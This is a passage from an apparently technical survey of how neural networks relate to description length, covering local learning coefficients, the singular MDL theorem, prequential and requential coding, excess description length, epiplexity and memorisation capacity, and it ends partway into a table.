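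Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, gives a rule for reading λ off a formula. Suppose that in suitable coordinates the loss is a product of powers u₁^k₁ · u₂^k₂ ⋯ and the volume element is a product u₁^h₁ · u₂^h₂ ⋯, apart from factors that never reach zero. Then λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it. (If it takes several coordinate systems to cover the neighbourhood, the smallest value among them counts.)

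The loss w₁²w₂² already has this form, with h = 0 and k = 2 for both coordinates, so λ = ½ and m = 2. The loss w₁² depends on only one coordinate, so m = 1. For the disc, we use polar coordinates, where the loss is r² and the area element is proportional to r, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1. A theorem Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 guarantees that suitable coordinates exist for every analytic loss, but finding them for a large network is usually impossible in practice.

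Solutions with the same loss can have different LLCs. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂² is zero wherever either weight is zero. Near the point (0.5, 0), the loss behaves like w₂², so the LLC λ is ½. Near (0, 0.5), it behaves like w₁⁴, so λ is ¼.

The logarithmic factor also makes λ hard to measure from volumes at two tolerances. For w₁²w₂², the code length rises by 2.8 bits as ε falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Dividing by log₂ 100 gives an estimate of 0.43 for λ, whose true value is 0.5. The estimate improves only to 0.44 between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁸.

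Units that the task does not need can greatly reduce a network's λ. For example, suppose five hidden units are enough to produce the true function, but the network has ten, along with ten inputs, one output, no biases and a smooth activation function. Each hidden unit has 11 weights, so the network has 110 parameters, and half that count is 55. If the output weights of the five spare units are zero, their 50 input weights have no effect on the output. The spare units then add only five directions in which the loss rises, while the five needed units have 55 weights. So λ is at most 55/2 + 5/2 = 30, which agrees with Kurumadani's upper bound.

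### The singular MDL theorem

Classical MDL deals with regular models, in which different parameter settings always give different predictions and the loss rises quadratically in every direction around the best setting. With n independent observations, a regular model with d parameters needs about (d/2) log n bits on top of the ideal code length. Grünwald and Roos give the example of a coin with an unknown bias, which has one parameter and so needs ½ log n bits, apart from a constant. For a binary sequence of 10,000 digits, ½ log n is 6.6 bits. Encoding the bias more precisely would waste bits, because 10,000 digits determine it only to within about half a percentage point.

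Urdshals and colleagues obtained the corresponding result for singular models by constructing a two-part code whose length depends on λ instead of d/2.

A parameter can take infinitely many values, so the sender and receiver first agree on a finite grid of distributions rather than weight settings. Every distribution the model can express must be within a KL divergence of ε from some grid point. All weight settings that give the same predictions then share a grid point, and the code uses no bits to distinguish them.

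Each grid point p* gets a codeword of length

log(Vol(W)/V(ε)),

where Vol(W) is the volume of the whole parameter space and V(ε) is the volume of settings whose distributions are within ε of p*. Distributions that many weight settings produce therefore have short codewords. The volumes act as probabilities, so they must not add up to more than the whole space. Urdshals and colleagues treat this as approximately true, on the grounds that a careful choice of grid points keeps the overlap small.

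To send n observations, the sender finds the distribution that fits them best, rounds it to the nearest grid point p*, transmits the codeword for p* and encodes the observations with it. Let q be the true distribution. The redundancy, the number of bits beyond what a code built from q would use, is

Rₙ = log(Vol(W)/V(ε)) + n · KL(q‖p*) + a random fluctuation.

A finer grid makes p* more accurate but its codeword longer. If the KL divergence is about ε, the codeword and the extra code length for the data add up to roughly λ ln(1/ε) + nε nats. This sum is smallest at ε = λ/n, and the proof uses the same scaling, setting ε = a/n for a constant a. A finer grid would encode differences too small to detect from n observations, because even the best-fitting distribution is about 1/n away from q. Making the grid k times coarser shortens the codeword by only λ log k, while the extra code length for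 the data grows in proportion to k.

With ε = a/n, the last two terms of Rₙ stay bounded with high probability. Putting the volume law into the remaining term gives the theorem:

Rₙ = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. In a regular model, the good settings fill an ellipsoid whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). Then λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives back the classical formula. With a million observations, the network with five spare hidden units has a leading term of at most 30 × 19.9 = 598 bits, compared with 1,096 for a regular model with as many weights.

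Bits-back coding leads to the same leading term. Its total cost is KL(Q‖P) plus the average length of the data when Q supplies the weights. If Q can be any distribution instead of a set of independent Gaussians, the lowest possible cost is

Fₙ = −log ∫ P(w) · e^(−nLₙ(w)) dw,

where Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the data. Physicists call a quantity of this form a free energy. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give its expansion around a solution w* as nLₙ(w*) + λ log n + O(log log n). So the two-part code, which commits to a single grid point, costs no more to leading order than a code that averages over all the weights. The restriction to independent noise can matter, though. When the loss depends only on (w₁ + w₂)², independent Gaussians pay log n for the two weights instead of ½ log n.

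The expansion also shows how the preferred solution can change with the amount of data. Suppose one solution has a λ that is 50 higher than another's but a loss that is 0.01 nats lower per example. With 10,000 examples, the more complex solution uses 100 fewer nats for the data but 460 more for the model. With 100,000 examples, it uses 1,000 fewer for the data and 576 more for the model. Its total code becomes the shorter one at about 54,500 examples.

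### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the data to be independent draws from a distribution that the model can express exactly, and text meets neither condition. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe theoretical weakness for language, and suggest treating each stretch of text that fills the model's context window as a single observation. With windows of 2,048 tokens, this divides n by 2,048 and lowers λ log₂ n by 11λ bits, so the unspecified remainder has to account for the difference. One can still define the LLC at a minimum of the expected loss when no setting of the weights gives the true distribution, but the theorem as stated does not cover that case.

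The proof also requires a bounded parameter space, a finite set of outcomes whose probabilities all stay above some fixed minimum, and an analytic loss. Urdshals and colleagues assume the set is finite only to simplify the proof. Networks built from ReLU units, whose output max(0, z) has a corner at zero, do not generally have an analytic loss.

For large networks, the most serious limitation may be that n goes to infinity while the model stays fixed. The remainder is constant in n, but it can grow with the number of weights. Take a regular model with a billion weights between −1 and 1, each of which adds wᵢ² to the loss. At ε = 10⁻⁴, the λ term is 6.6 bits per weight, while the remainder is 13.9 bits per weight, because the tolerance is divided among a billion weights. Comparing two solutions by λ alone is therefore safe only if their remainders are similar or log n is large enough to outweigh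 the difference.

### From volume to bits per weight

The theorem concerns a code that nobody can run on a large network, whereas practical compression rounds weights to a grid. Urdshals and colleagues connect the two with a less formal argument. A grid with spacing h divides the parameter space into cells with a volume of about h^d. If the cell around the solution lies entirely inside the good region, rounding cannot raise the loss by more than ε. They replace this requirement with the weaker condition that the cell has no more volume than the good region:

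h^d ≤ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The number of grid values per weight is proportional to 1/h. Taking the largest h that the condition allows gives an estimate of the bits needed per weight,

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

plus a correction of order log log(1/ε)/d. For a fixed tolerance, the bits per weight should rise in proportion to the LLC.

The weak step is comparing volumes instead of checking that a cell fits inside the good region. A cell can have less volume than the region and still stick out of it. For the loss w₁² at ε = 10⁻⁴, the formula gives ¼ × 13.3 = 3.3 bits per weight, or ten intervals on each axis, so the cells are squares with sides of 0.2. Each cell has the same area as the good strip, but the strip is only 0.02 wide. Rounding can move w₁ by up to 0.1, which raises the loss to 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance.

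The total of 6.6 bits is right for this loss, but all of them have to go to w₁. A grid with the same spacing for both weights needs 6.6 bits for each, or 13.3 in total. The same formula gives 13.3 bits for the regular loss w₁² + w₂², so the uniform grid saves nothing over the regular case.

For w₁²w₂², no division of 4.2 bits between the two weights guarantees a loss within the tolerance. A square with the same area as the cross has sides of about 0.47, and the loss at its corners is 31 times the tolerance. The largest square around the origin that fits inside the cross has sides of 0.2, and specifying it takes 6.6 bits, compared with 4.2 for the cross.

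A grid cell that fits inside the good region cannot have more volume than the region, so up to constants, the estimate is a lower bound on the bits needed to guarantee a fit. A compressor may need fewer bits if it looks beyond the nearest grid point, because it needs only one grid point in the good region. GPTQ does this by adjusting later weights to compensate for earlier rounding. The argument gives a reason to expect compressibility and λ to be related, but it does not prove that they are proportional.

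### The rescaling objection

Flatness seems flawed as a measure of complexity, because it can change while the function stays the same. Dinh and colleagues showed this for networks with ReLU units. Multiplying all the weights entering a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing all the weights leaving it by α does not change the network's outputs. But it divides the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the incoming weights by α² and multiplies those with respect to the outgoing weights by α². A suitable choice of α can therefore make the sharpest curvature at any minimum with non-zero curvature arbitrarily large.

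The effect appears even in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the network computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x) and its task is to reproduce positive inputs. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the squared-error loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)² for positive w₁. Setting (w₁, w₂) to (1, 1) or (10, 0.1) gives the same function, but the largest curvature of the loss is 4 at the first setting and about 200 at the second.

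Measuring the volume of the whole connected region does not help if the weights are unbounded. Dinh and colleagues proved that the region then has infinite volume around every minimum of a network with one hidden ReLU layer, provided neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima would be equally flat by this measure. In the example, the good settings form a band along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the band gets thinner as w₁ grows but never ends.

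However, λ does not change under a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Near any point, such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants. V(ε) therefore changes by at most a constant factor, and −log V(ε) by at most a constant number of bits, so the exponent λ stays the same. Cullen and colleagues contrast λ with flatness measures based on second derivatives, which can change with the coordinates. In the example, the loss rises quadratically across the curve and not at all along it, so λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

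The constant does change. Within a small circle of fixed radius, the band of good settings is about seven times narrower at (10, 0.1), so specifying it takes 2.8 more bits. The number of bits also depends on the size of the allowed parameter space. If both weights must lie between −10 and 10, the band fills 0.023% of the space at ε = 10⁻⁴ and takes 12.1 bits to specify. With limits of −100 and 100, it takes 17.7 bits.

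Practical measurements include these constants because they use a fixed tolerance. A quantiser that uses the same step for both weights needs a step about five times finer at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1). Giving each layer its own scale removes this effect, but not the effects of other coordinate changes.

The smooth inverse is also necessary. If we write a weight as w = u³ and train u instead, the loss w² becomes u⁶, and its λ falls from ½ to 1/6. The network can still compute the same functions, but equal volumes of u no longer correspond to comparable volumes of w near zero. Counting volume in u therefore amounts to agreeing on a different code. Bits-back coding also depends on a prior agreement. As Dinh and colleagues point out, a KL divergence does not change with the parameters used, but only if we convert both Q and P to the new parameters.

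Rescaling symmetry alone reduces λ very little. Cullen and colleagues derived the LLC for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. A unit with r inputs and s outputs has r + s weights, but one degree of freedom among them only rescales the unit without changing the function. For K units in general position, λ = K(r + s − 1)/2, as long as the hidden layer is not wide enough to produce every function of this type. In a network for addition modulo 113, each unit has 226 inputs and 113 outputs, so λ is 338/339 of its value for a regular model. If only some of the units are distinct and active, the same formula holds under similar conditions with K counting only those units, so λ can be much lower.

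### Small weights and short programs

The size of the weights offers another route from parameters to description length. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly and can extend their working memory, so that they can run any program. Every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and cannot exceed a fixed maximum. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest weights that compute f satisfy

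min ‖θ‖ₚᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where ‖θ‖ₚᵖ is the sum of the absolute weights raised to the power p. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity. Despite the paper's title, the minimum norm is not equal to the complexity but smaller by a logarithmic factor.

The proof works by counting non-zero weights. Each one adds at least δᵖ to the norm, so a network whose norm is N in units of δᵖ has at most N of them. Recording each one's position takes about log₂ N bits, and recording their values takes only a constant number of bits per unit of norm. A program of about N log₂ N bits can therefore simulate the network. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of non-zero entries in a large, mostly zero matrix, read the entries out one at a time, and then run the program. Because there are so many possible patterns, each non-zero entry carries about log₂ K(f)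 bits.

Musat's construction approaches the limit slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, the formula predicts about 50,000 non-zero weights, but the matrix in the construction uses about 376,000. At a billion bits, the matrix still uses almost three times as many as the formula predicts. A better construction might narrow this difference, but the theorem does not give a usable conversion from norm to bits for networks of ordinary size.

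A network's norm depends on rescaling, just as its flatness does. In the example with one hidden unit, w₁² + w₂² is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). The theorem avoids this dependence by taking the minimum norm over all networks that compute the function. But this minimum is uncomputable, because an algorithm that found it would also give arbitrarily large lower bounds on K, which Chaitin's theorem rules out.

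Musat also shows that training with weight decay would give an asymptotically optimal two-part code if it reached the global minimum and the penalty had the right strength, which grows with the logarithm of the total code length. The result does not cover the solutions training finds in practice. It also does not apply to ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers, unless they can write out intermediate steps.

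Musat found evidence that, in looped networks, functions with short programs do not automatically occupy a large share of the parameter space, even when networks with small weights can compute them. He considered ever larger networks with every weight drawn independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of non-zero weights goes to infinity, the probability of drawing a network with a small norm goes to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost all the networks never output anything. Musat leaves open whether distributions with infinitely many expected non-zero weights could still favour simple functions in some other way.

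## Codes that transmit the training run instead of the weights

A training run can take far fewer bits to describe than the weights it produces, as in the earlier example of a network trained on ten short texts. Several codes therefore describe what the network learned from, so that the receiver can recover the weights by training the network again.

### Prequential coding

Prequential coding, the oldest of these codes, goes back to a 1984 paper by the statistician Philip Dawid. The name is short for "predictive sequential". The sender transmits the data in blocks and encodes each block with a model trained on the earlier ones. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied the method to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), using it to compress datasets and networks together.

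Suppose a sender and a receiver both have 400 images, each from one of ten classes, but only the sender has the labels. Both start with the same untrained network and training procedure, including the random seed. The sender splits the labels into four blocks of 100. Neither side has a trained network yet, so the sender encodes the first block by treating all ten classes as equally likely, which takes 3.32 bits per label. Both sides then train their copies on the first block and get identical networks. The sender encodes the second block with that network's probabilities, the receiver decodes it, and both train again on the two blocks together.

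| Block | Model that encodes it | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None: all ten classes equally likely | 332 |
| 2 | Network trained on block 1 | 150 |
| 3 | Network trained on blocks 1 and 2 | 80 |
| 4 | Network trained on blocks 1 to 3 | 50 |
| Total | | 612 |

Without a network, the labels would take 1,329 bits. After the fourth block, the receiver trains on all 400 labels and ends up with exactly the sender's final network, although the sender transmitted no weights. The code length depends on how quickly the network learns to predict labels it has not yet seen, not on the number of weights, and it equals the area under the curve of the network's loss on new data. For a language model that reads each text only once, the training log already contains this curve, because the software computes the loss on each batch before updating the weights.

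The prequential code has the same length as a code from the previous section in the ideal case where each prediction averages over all weight settings, favoring those that fit the earlier labels better. The product of the predicted probabilities is then the average likelihood of all the labels under the prior, so the total code length is the free energy Fₙ, with its model term of λ log n. The loss on the i-th example is about λ/i nats above the minimum, and these excesses add up to roughly λ ln n. Gradient descent produces one weight setting instead of an average, so the formula does not directly apply to networks trained in the usual way.

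### Is the regret the size of the model?

Suppose the final network in the example can encode all 400 training labels in 40 bits. Information theorists call the difference between 612 and 40, which is 572 bits, the regret. One could treat the regret as the size of the network, since the 612 bits describe both the labels and the network, and the 40 bits describe the labels once the network is known.

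For a long time this subtraction was only a heuristic. Every one of the 612 bits encodes a label, and no part of the message can be decoded on its own into the weights. Finzi and colleagues explain a second problem. For the shortest possible descriptions, the complexity of the model does equal, up to small terms, the complexity of data and model together minus that of the data given the model. But 612 and 40 are only upper bounds on those two quantities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound. If a pattern in the network's errors allowed a better code to describe the labels in 10 bits, the model could take as many as 602 bits. Even if a program of 572 bits does produce the network, it might run for far longer than the training did.

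Yang and colleagues worked out a description length that the regret does bound. Their proof uses the distribution of final weights that the training procedure produces for given inputs, when the labels vary as they do in reality. A code built from this distribution gives short codewords to weights that training often produces. If training is deterministic, then on average

regret ≥ H(θ|X) + KL(P‖Q).

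Here H(θ|X) is the average codeword length of the weights θ for a receiver who knows the inputs X. The second term compares the true label distribution P with the distribution Q implied by the prequential code. Neither term can be negative, so the expected regret is at least the expected description length of the weights. If training involves random choices, bits-back coding recovers the bits used to encode those choices, leaving only the information that the weights share with the labels.

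The theorem requires the final network to give the training labels at least as high a probability as an ideal observer would, who sees the inputs and the final weights and knows both P and the training procedure. In the example, the network gives the 400 labels a joint probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, so the weights must leave the observer with at least 40 bits of uncertainty about the labels. Yang and colleagues argue that this condition typically holds when the network fits its training data almost perfectly and many different label sequences lead to the same weights. It fails if the network underfits, or if it memorises so strongly that the observer could almost identify the labels from the weights. Nobody can check the condition directly, because there is no formula for the distribution of trained weights.

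If every image has exactly one correct label, the ideal observer has no uncertainty left, so the condition requires the network's training loss to be exactly zero. Violating the condition does little harm when the loss is small. The weights cannot share more information with the labels than the labels contain, so the full prequential length of 612 bits is a valid bound on average even without the condition. The condition is needed only for subtracting the last 40 bits.

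A more serious limitation is that the code for the weights requires the receiver to know the true distribution of the labels. When the images determine the labels, such a receiver can already work out which network training will produce. The description length of the weights is then zero, however much the network has learned. All 612 bits belong to the KL term, which measures how slowly the network learned to predict. The theorem makes the heuristic precise, but it assumes a receiver who knows far more than any real receiver does.

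Yang and colleagues also tested whether the regret predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on its training data and on new data. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, varying the depth, batch size, weight decay and random seed. Among networks with training accuracy above 85%, the regret had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the gap, whether they measured the gap in loss or in classification error. An earlier estimate of the information in the weights had a correlation of 0.25 for loss and 0.08 for error, and the best of the other measures reached 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error.

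On 99 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the correlations were again 0.9 or higher. Three of these networks had negative regret, which cannot bound any description length. Strong weight decay had kept their training accuracy below 25%, so encoding the training labels with the final networks took more bits than the prequential code.

Part of the correlation follows from how the regret is defined. In a prequential code, the network predicts the second half of the labels after training on nearly half the data or more, without having seen those labels. Their code length is therefore close to a test loss, and subtracting the training loss gives something similar to the generalisation gap. The experiments show that one can estimate the gap without setting aside test data, but they are weak evidence that the description length of the weights explains it.

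### Excess description length

The regret includes anything that helps the final network with its own training labels, even if it is useless elsewhere. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, leave this part out by subtracting the loss on new data instead. For n training examples,

EDL = prequential code length − n × (test loss of the final network).

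If the final network in the example needs 0.3 bits per label on new images, it encodes 400 new labels in 120 bits, and the excess description length (EDL) is 612 − 120 = 492 bits. The regret is 80 bits larger because the network needs only 0.1 bits per label on its training images.

Random labels show how far the two measures can differ. Suppose each of the 400 labels comes from rolling a ten-sided die. A network that gives all ten values equal probability on unseen examples needs 3.32 bits per label, both during training and afterwards, so the EDL is zero. If training continues until the network has memorised all the labels, the regret is 1,329 bits. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend random labels as a check on any measurement of EDL. The zero EDL assumes that memorising leaves the test loss unchanged. In practice, a network that has memorised random labels may make confident guesses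 about new examples, which raises its test loss and can push the EDL below zero.

Donoway and colleagues prove that the EDL is never negative on average if no training step raises the expected loss on new data. A learning rate that is too high can break this condition, as can training long after the test loss has stopped falling. The EDL per example matches an older measure, surplus description length, when data is unlimited and training reaches the best loss the architecture allows. The older measure subtracts the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown, whereas computing the EDL requires only a training log and a test set.

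The EDL gives little weight to rare skills because it is an average over new data. A rule that saves one bit on 1% of inputs contributes about 0.01 bits per example, however complicated the rule is. The EDL also depends on the order of the examples and the training procedure. A higher learning rate might worsen early predictions but improve the final network, and both would raise the EDL. Two runs could end at the same weights with different EDLs.

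Donoway and colleagues point out that a single label can settle which of many rules governs the data. They also claim that the label can share log m bits of information with the choice among m rules even when its own entropy is small, but this is possible only for a particular label, not on average. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" then removes all 10 bits of uncertainty about the rule, but encoding it also takes 10 bits because the learner gave that answer a probability of 1/1,024. Averaged over possible answers, a yes-or-no label never provides more than one bit.

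The measure is meant to distinguish two effects of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability the model already has, which should take few bits, or teach it a new one, which should take many. Donoway and colleagues preview results from a companion paper on models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The experiments fine-tuned only a small set of weights and looked for the threshold at which this began to do worse than fine-tuning the whole model. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trained weight for abilities the model already had, and above 1 bit for new ones. When a model first learned multiplication in a different notation, the thresholds for the later task dropped by a factor of 10 to 100, which fits the idea that the model had less to learn in the second round of training.

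### Requential coding

Prequential coding has a serious drawback for language models because every token adds its entropy to the code, even after the model has stopped learning. For example, a model with 100 million weights takes 3.2 billion bits to store at 32 bits per weight. If it trains on 2 billion tokens with an average loss above 1.6 bits per token, the prequential code is longer than the uncompressed weights.

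Most of those bits specify exactly which texts the model read. But the receiver doesn't need these particular texts, because others from the same source would produce an equally good model. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model generate its own training data and transmits only the information needed to choose among its samples.

The method uses two models, a student and a teacher. The student is the model to be compressed, and the sender and the receiver each have a copy. The teacher trains on real data, and only the sender has it.

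1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. A shared random seed makes the series identical for sender and receiver.
2. The sender uses the teacher to select one candidate, in such a way that the selected batches follow the teacher's distribution instead of the student's.
3. The sender transmits the number of the selected candidate.
4. The receiver generates that candidate, and both sides train their copies of the student on it.

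Suppose the student assigns equal probability to 1,024 words at every position, while the teacher has learned that only a certain 512 of them can occur. Encoding a real batch of 20 words with the student's probabilities would take 200 bits. In requential coding, one candidate batch in 2²⁰ consists entirely of permitted words, so the number of the first suitable candidate is around a million and takes about 21 bits to encode. The shared list of random weight settings in the previous section works the same way. If the teacher rules out no batches but gives some a higher probability than others, the sender can accept each candidate with a probability proportional to the ratio between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for it.

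More efficient selection rules bring the message close to the theoretical minimum, the KL divergence from teacher to student. Qiu and colleagues prove that if Qₜ is the teacher and Pₜ the student at step t, the expected lengths of the messages add up to at most

Σₜ [KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Qₜ‖Pₜ)) + 5.21].

Only the first term matters for large batches. If the KL divergence between teacher and student is 0.01 bits per token, it comes to 5,243 bits for a batch of 524,288 tokens, and the other two terms add 30. The length does not depend on the number of weights or on the entropy of the text, so a batch takes few bits to encode when the two models agree, even if its text is unpredictable.

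The sender can choose any teacher, but a good one stays slightly ahead of the student and close to it. Qiu and colleagues give the teacher the same architecture and starting weights as the student, and average its recent weights to smooth out fluctuations. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until it performs as well as before. The new teacher usually predicts more like the student than the old one did, which shortens later messages. The extra training adds no bits because the student does not train during it.

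### How short the codes are

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on three kinds of data: English text split into characters, web text split into the usual tokens, and grey-scale images split into pixels. They used models with about 100 million weights and measured each model's code after 2 billion training tokens. Per token, the requential code was between ten and a hundred times shorter than the prequential one. In total, the requential code took less than 4 bits per weight on all three datasets, and much less on the characters and images. The prequential code was longer than the 32-bit weights. Even the heuristic that subtracts the final model's code length for the data gave a larger number than the requential code.

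The 4-bit benchmark favours quantisation in one respect, because it assumes that rounding to 4 bits does no damage. But it leaves out quantisers such as WaterSIC, which can go below 4 bits with a moderate rise in loss. The students also benefited indirectly from data that their token count excludes. With the resets, their teachers could use up to 5 billion tokens of real data, or 20 billion for web text.

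For compute-optimal language models, which train on about 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues report a rate near 1 bit per weight, or about 0.05 bits per training token. Except among the smallest models, the bits per weight fall as the models grow, even though the amount of data grows in proportion. Qiu and colleagues use these code lengths to derive guarantees about performance on new data. The requential code is less favourable for small models that train for much longer, because each further step adds to its length while the quantised file stays the same size.

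Qiu and colleagues trained families of models, the largest with a billion weights, and measured how many bits the code needed for each model to reach the final loss of the smallest. The code became shorter as the number of weights increased a hundredfold. For the largest models it was far below 1 bit per weight, the minimum when every rounded weight gets its own codeword. Larger models learn more from each token, so they reach a given loss in fewer steps and the code needs fewer messages.

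Qiu and colleagues trained up to eight models with 77 million weights each on the same selected batches and averaged their predictions. A single series of messages is enough to reconstruct all eight. The group followed the teacher more closely than one model did, so it needed a shorter code to reach the same loss, despite having eight times as many weights.

These comparisons use upper bounds, and the bounds for larger models also benefit from more computation. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small models would compress further if a larger model helped to encode their training data. The results show that a model with more weights need not store more information, but they do not establish that a large model computes a simpler function than a small model with the same loss.

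### Limits of requential coding

To compress a model trained in the ordinary way (the teacher), one has to train a student to imitate it. The code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher. This method takes a full training run, whereas a quantiser works on the finished weights. Measuring the code length alone takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

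Sending a model this way is usually impractical because the number of candidates the sender has to examine grows as 2 to the power of the KL divergence. For the batch with a divergence of 5,243 bits, that number has more than 1,500 digits. Dividing the batch into blocks of 1,000 tokens reduces the divergence to about 10 bits per block and the search to around a thousand candidates per block. But the two smaller terms in the bound then add 12 bits to every block, which more than doubles the length of the code. Qiu and colleagues avoid the search. They draw each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same statistical effect, and add up the KL divergences. Their proof guarantees that a code of about this length exists, which is enough for an upper bound on stored information. Decoding is much easier and takes about as long as ordinary training.

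The bound may also be well above the true minimum. The code grows with every training step, even if the model later forgets what it learned. If a model trained on French and then on Chinese until it had forgotten all its French, its code would still contain the French. Qiu and colleagues see this as an open problem, and they also expect better choices of teacher to shorten the code substantially.

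### Epiplexity

A strong enough code for models can measure how much there is to learn from a dataset. Qiu and colleagues compared several datasets of 5 billion tokens by the requential code length of a model trained on each. Random strings and simple repeating strings both gave short codes, images gave longer ones, and text gave the longest. The prequential code was about as long for random strings as for images and text, because its length also includes the entropy of the data.

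Such comparisons aim to measure epiplexity, the time-limited measure that Finzi and colleagues proposed for cases like AlphaZero. Their definition considers every program P that assigns probabilities to the data X, can also generate samples, and does each within T steps. Among these, P* is the program that minimises

|P| + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The length of P* is the epiplexity of X, and the second term for P* is its time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable within the limit.

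With no time limit, a pseudorandom number generator and its seed are a short description of the long sequence they produce. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for programs restricted to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has almost the maximum entropy and hardly any epiplexity.

Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. Training a network with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and applying it to a dataset takes another 2N per token. For each computing budget, they look for the N and D that give the shortest total code. They measure the model part of that code by either the requential length or the prequential difference. The prequential estimates are typically several times larger than the requential ones, but the two methods mostly rank similar datasets in the same order.

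In one experiment, they generated data with cellular automata. Each example starts from a row of 64 cells that are either 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. The network sees the starting row and has to predict the row after 48 steps. The three rules they tested have equally short descriptions but gave very different results:

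- Rule 15 produces a regular pattern. The network soon predicted it perfectly, so both epiplexity and entropy were low.
- Rule 30 produces apparent noise. The loss never improved, which means high entropy and almost no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces structures that move and collide. The loss kept falling as training went on, and the epiplexity was high.

These values depend on restricting the search to neural networks. A short ordinary program can simulate any of the three rules without error, using 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates per example, far fewer operations than a transformer needs for one prediction. If the search included such a program, all three datasets would have zero entropy and very little epiplexity. In general, the best total that a search finds is an upper bound on the length of the shortest two-part code, but the model part of the code it finds can be larger or smaller than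 the true epiplexity.

Another experiment with rule 54 shows how much the estimate can change when the search includes a better program. Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predict the final row directly with networks that first write out the intermediate rows. At small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter total code, and its epiplexity rose with more computation. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate rows gave the shorter code, and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the networks doing this had learned the short rule itself.

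## How many bits a parameter can hold

All the codes described so far give upper bounds on what a network stores. To get a lower bound, researchers train a network on data whose information content they know and count how many bits they can recover from the network. If it reproduces a million random bits, its weights must hold about that many, and no description of the network that preserves this ability can be much shorter than a million bits. By the 1980s, theorists had put the storage limit for single-layer perceptrons, the simplest neural networks, at 2 bits per parameter.

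### Unintended memorisation and capacity

A language model that gives the correct value of 2^100 may have memorised it from a training example or may have calculated it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this example to argue that a measure of memorisation must leave out what a model could know from general rules. They start from the total information that a trained model Θ̂ holds about its dataset X,

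mem(X, Θ̂) = H(X) − H(X|Θ̂),

which is the entropy of the dataset minus the entropy that remains for someone who has the model. Let Θ stand for the process that generated the data. The unintended memorisation is then

mem_U(X, Θ̂, Θ) = H(X|Θ) − H(X|Θ, Θ̂).

Someone who already knows Θ gains nothing from the general rules in the model, so this difference includes only information about the particular training data. Morris and colleagues call the rest of the total "generalisation" or "intended memorisation".

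Entropies are averages over many possible datasets and models, while in practice there is one of each. Morris and colleagues therefore replace the entropies with Kolmogorov complexities, and approximate those with the code lengths that models assign. A reference model θ takes the place of the true process. For a training example x and a trained model θ̂, the estimate is

log₂ max{p(x|θ̂), p(x|θ)} − log₂ p(x|θ).

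If a sentence takes 50 bits with the reference model and 20 with the trained model, the trained model has memorised 30 bits of it. If the trained model needs 60 bits, the maximum in the formula makes the result zero instead of −10. For independent examples, the true amount memorised about the whole dataset is at least the sum of the amounts for each example, so adding them up doesn't overcount.

The capacity of a training procedure L, which includes the architecture, is the most it can store about data from any source:

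Capacity(L) = max over X of mem(X, L(X)).

In practice, Morris and colleagues train the same network on larger and larger datasets and take the highest number of memorised bits.

### Filling a network with random strings

With ordinary text, the result depends on the choice of reference model. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training on strings of 64 random tokens, each drawn independently from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. Neither general rules nor other strings help predict a token, so a model can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits only if it has stored something about that string during training. A model that encodes 100,000 such strings in 500 bits each has memorised 204 bits of each, or 20.4 million bits in total.

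The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. Each trained for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step. Morris and colleagues repeated every combination of model and dataset size with five random seeds. The models memorised small datasets completely. On larger ones, the number of memorised bits levelled off at a value roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The average was 3.51 bits per parameter for training in the 16-bit BF16 format and 3.83 in the 32-bit FP32 format. The table gives the values for each depth and width, with BF16 first.

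| Layers | Width 32 | Width 64 | Width 128 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
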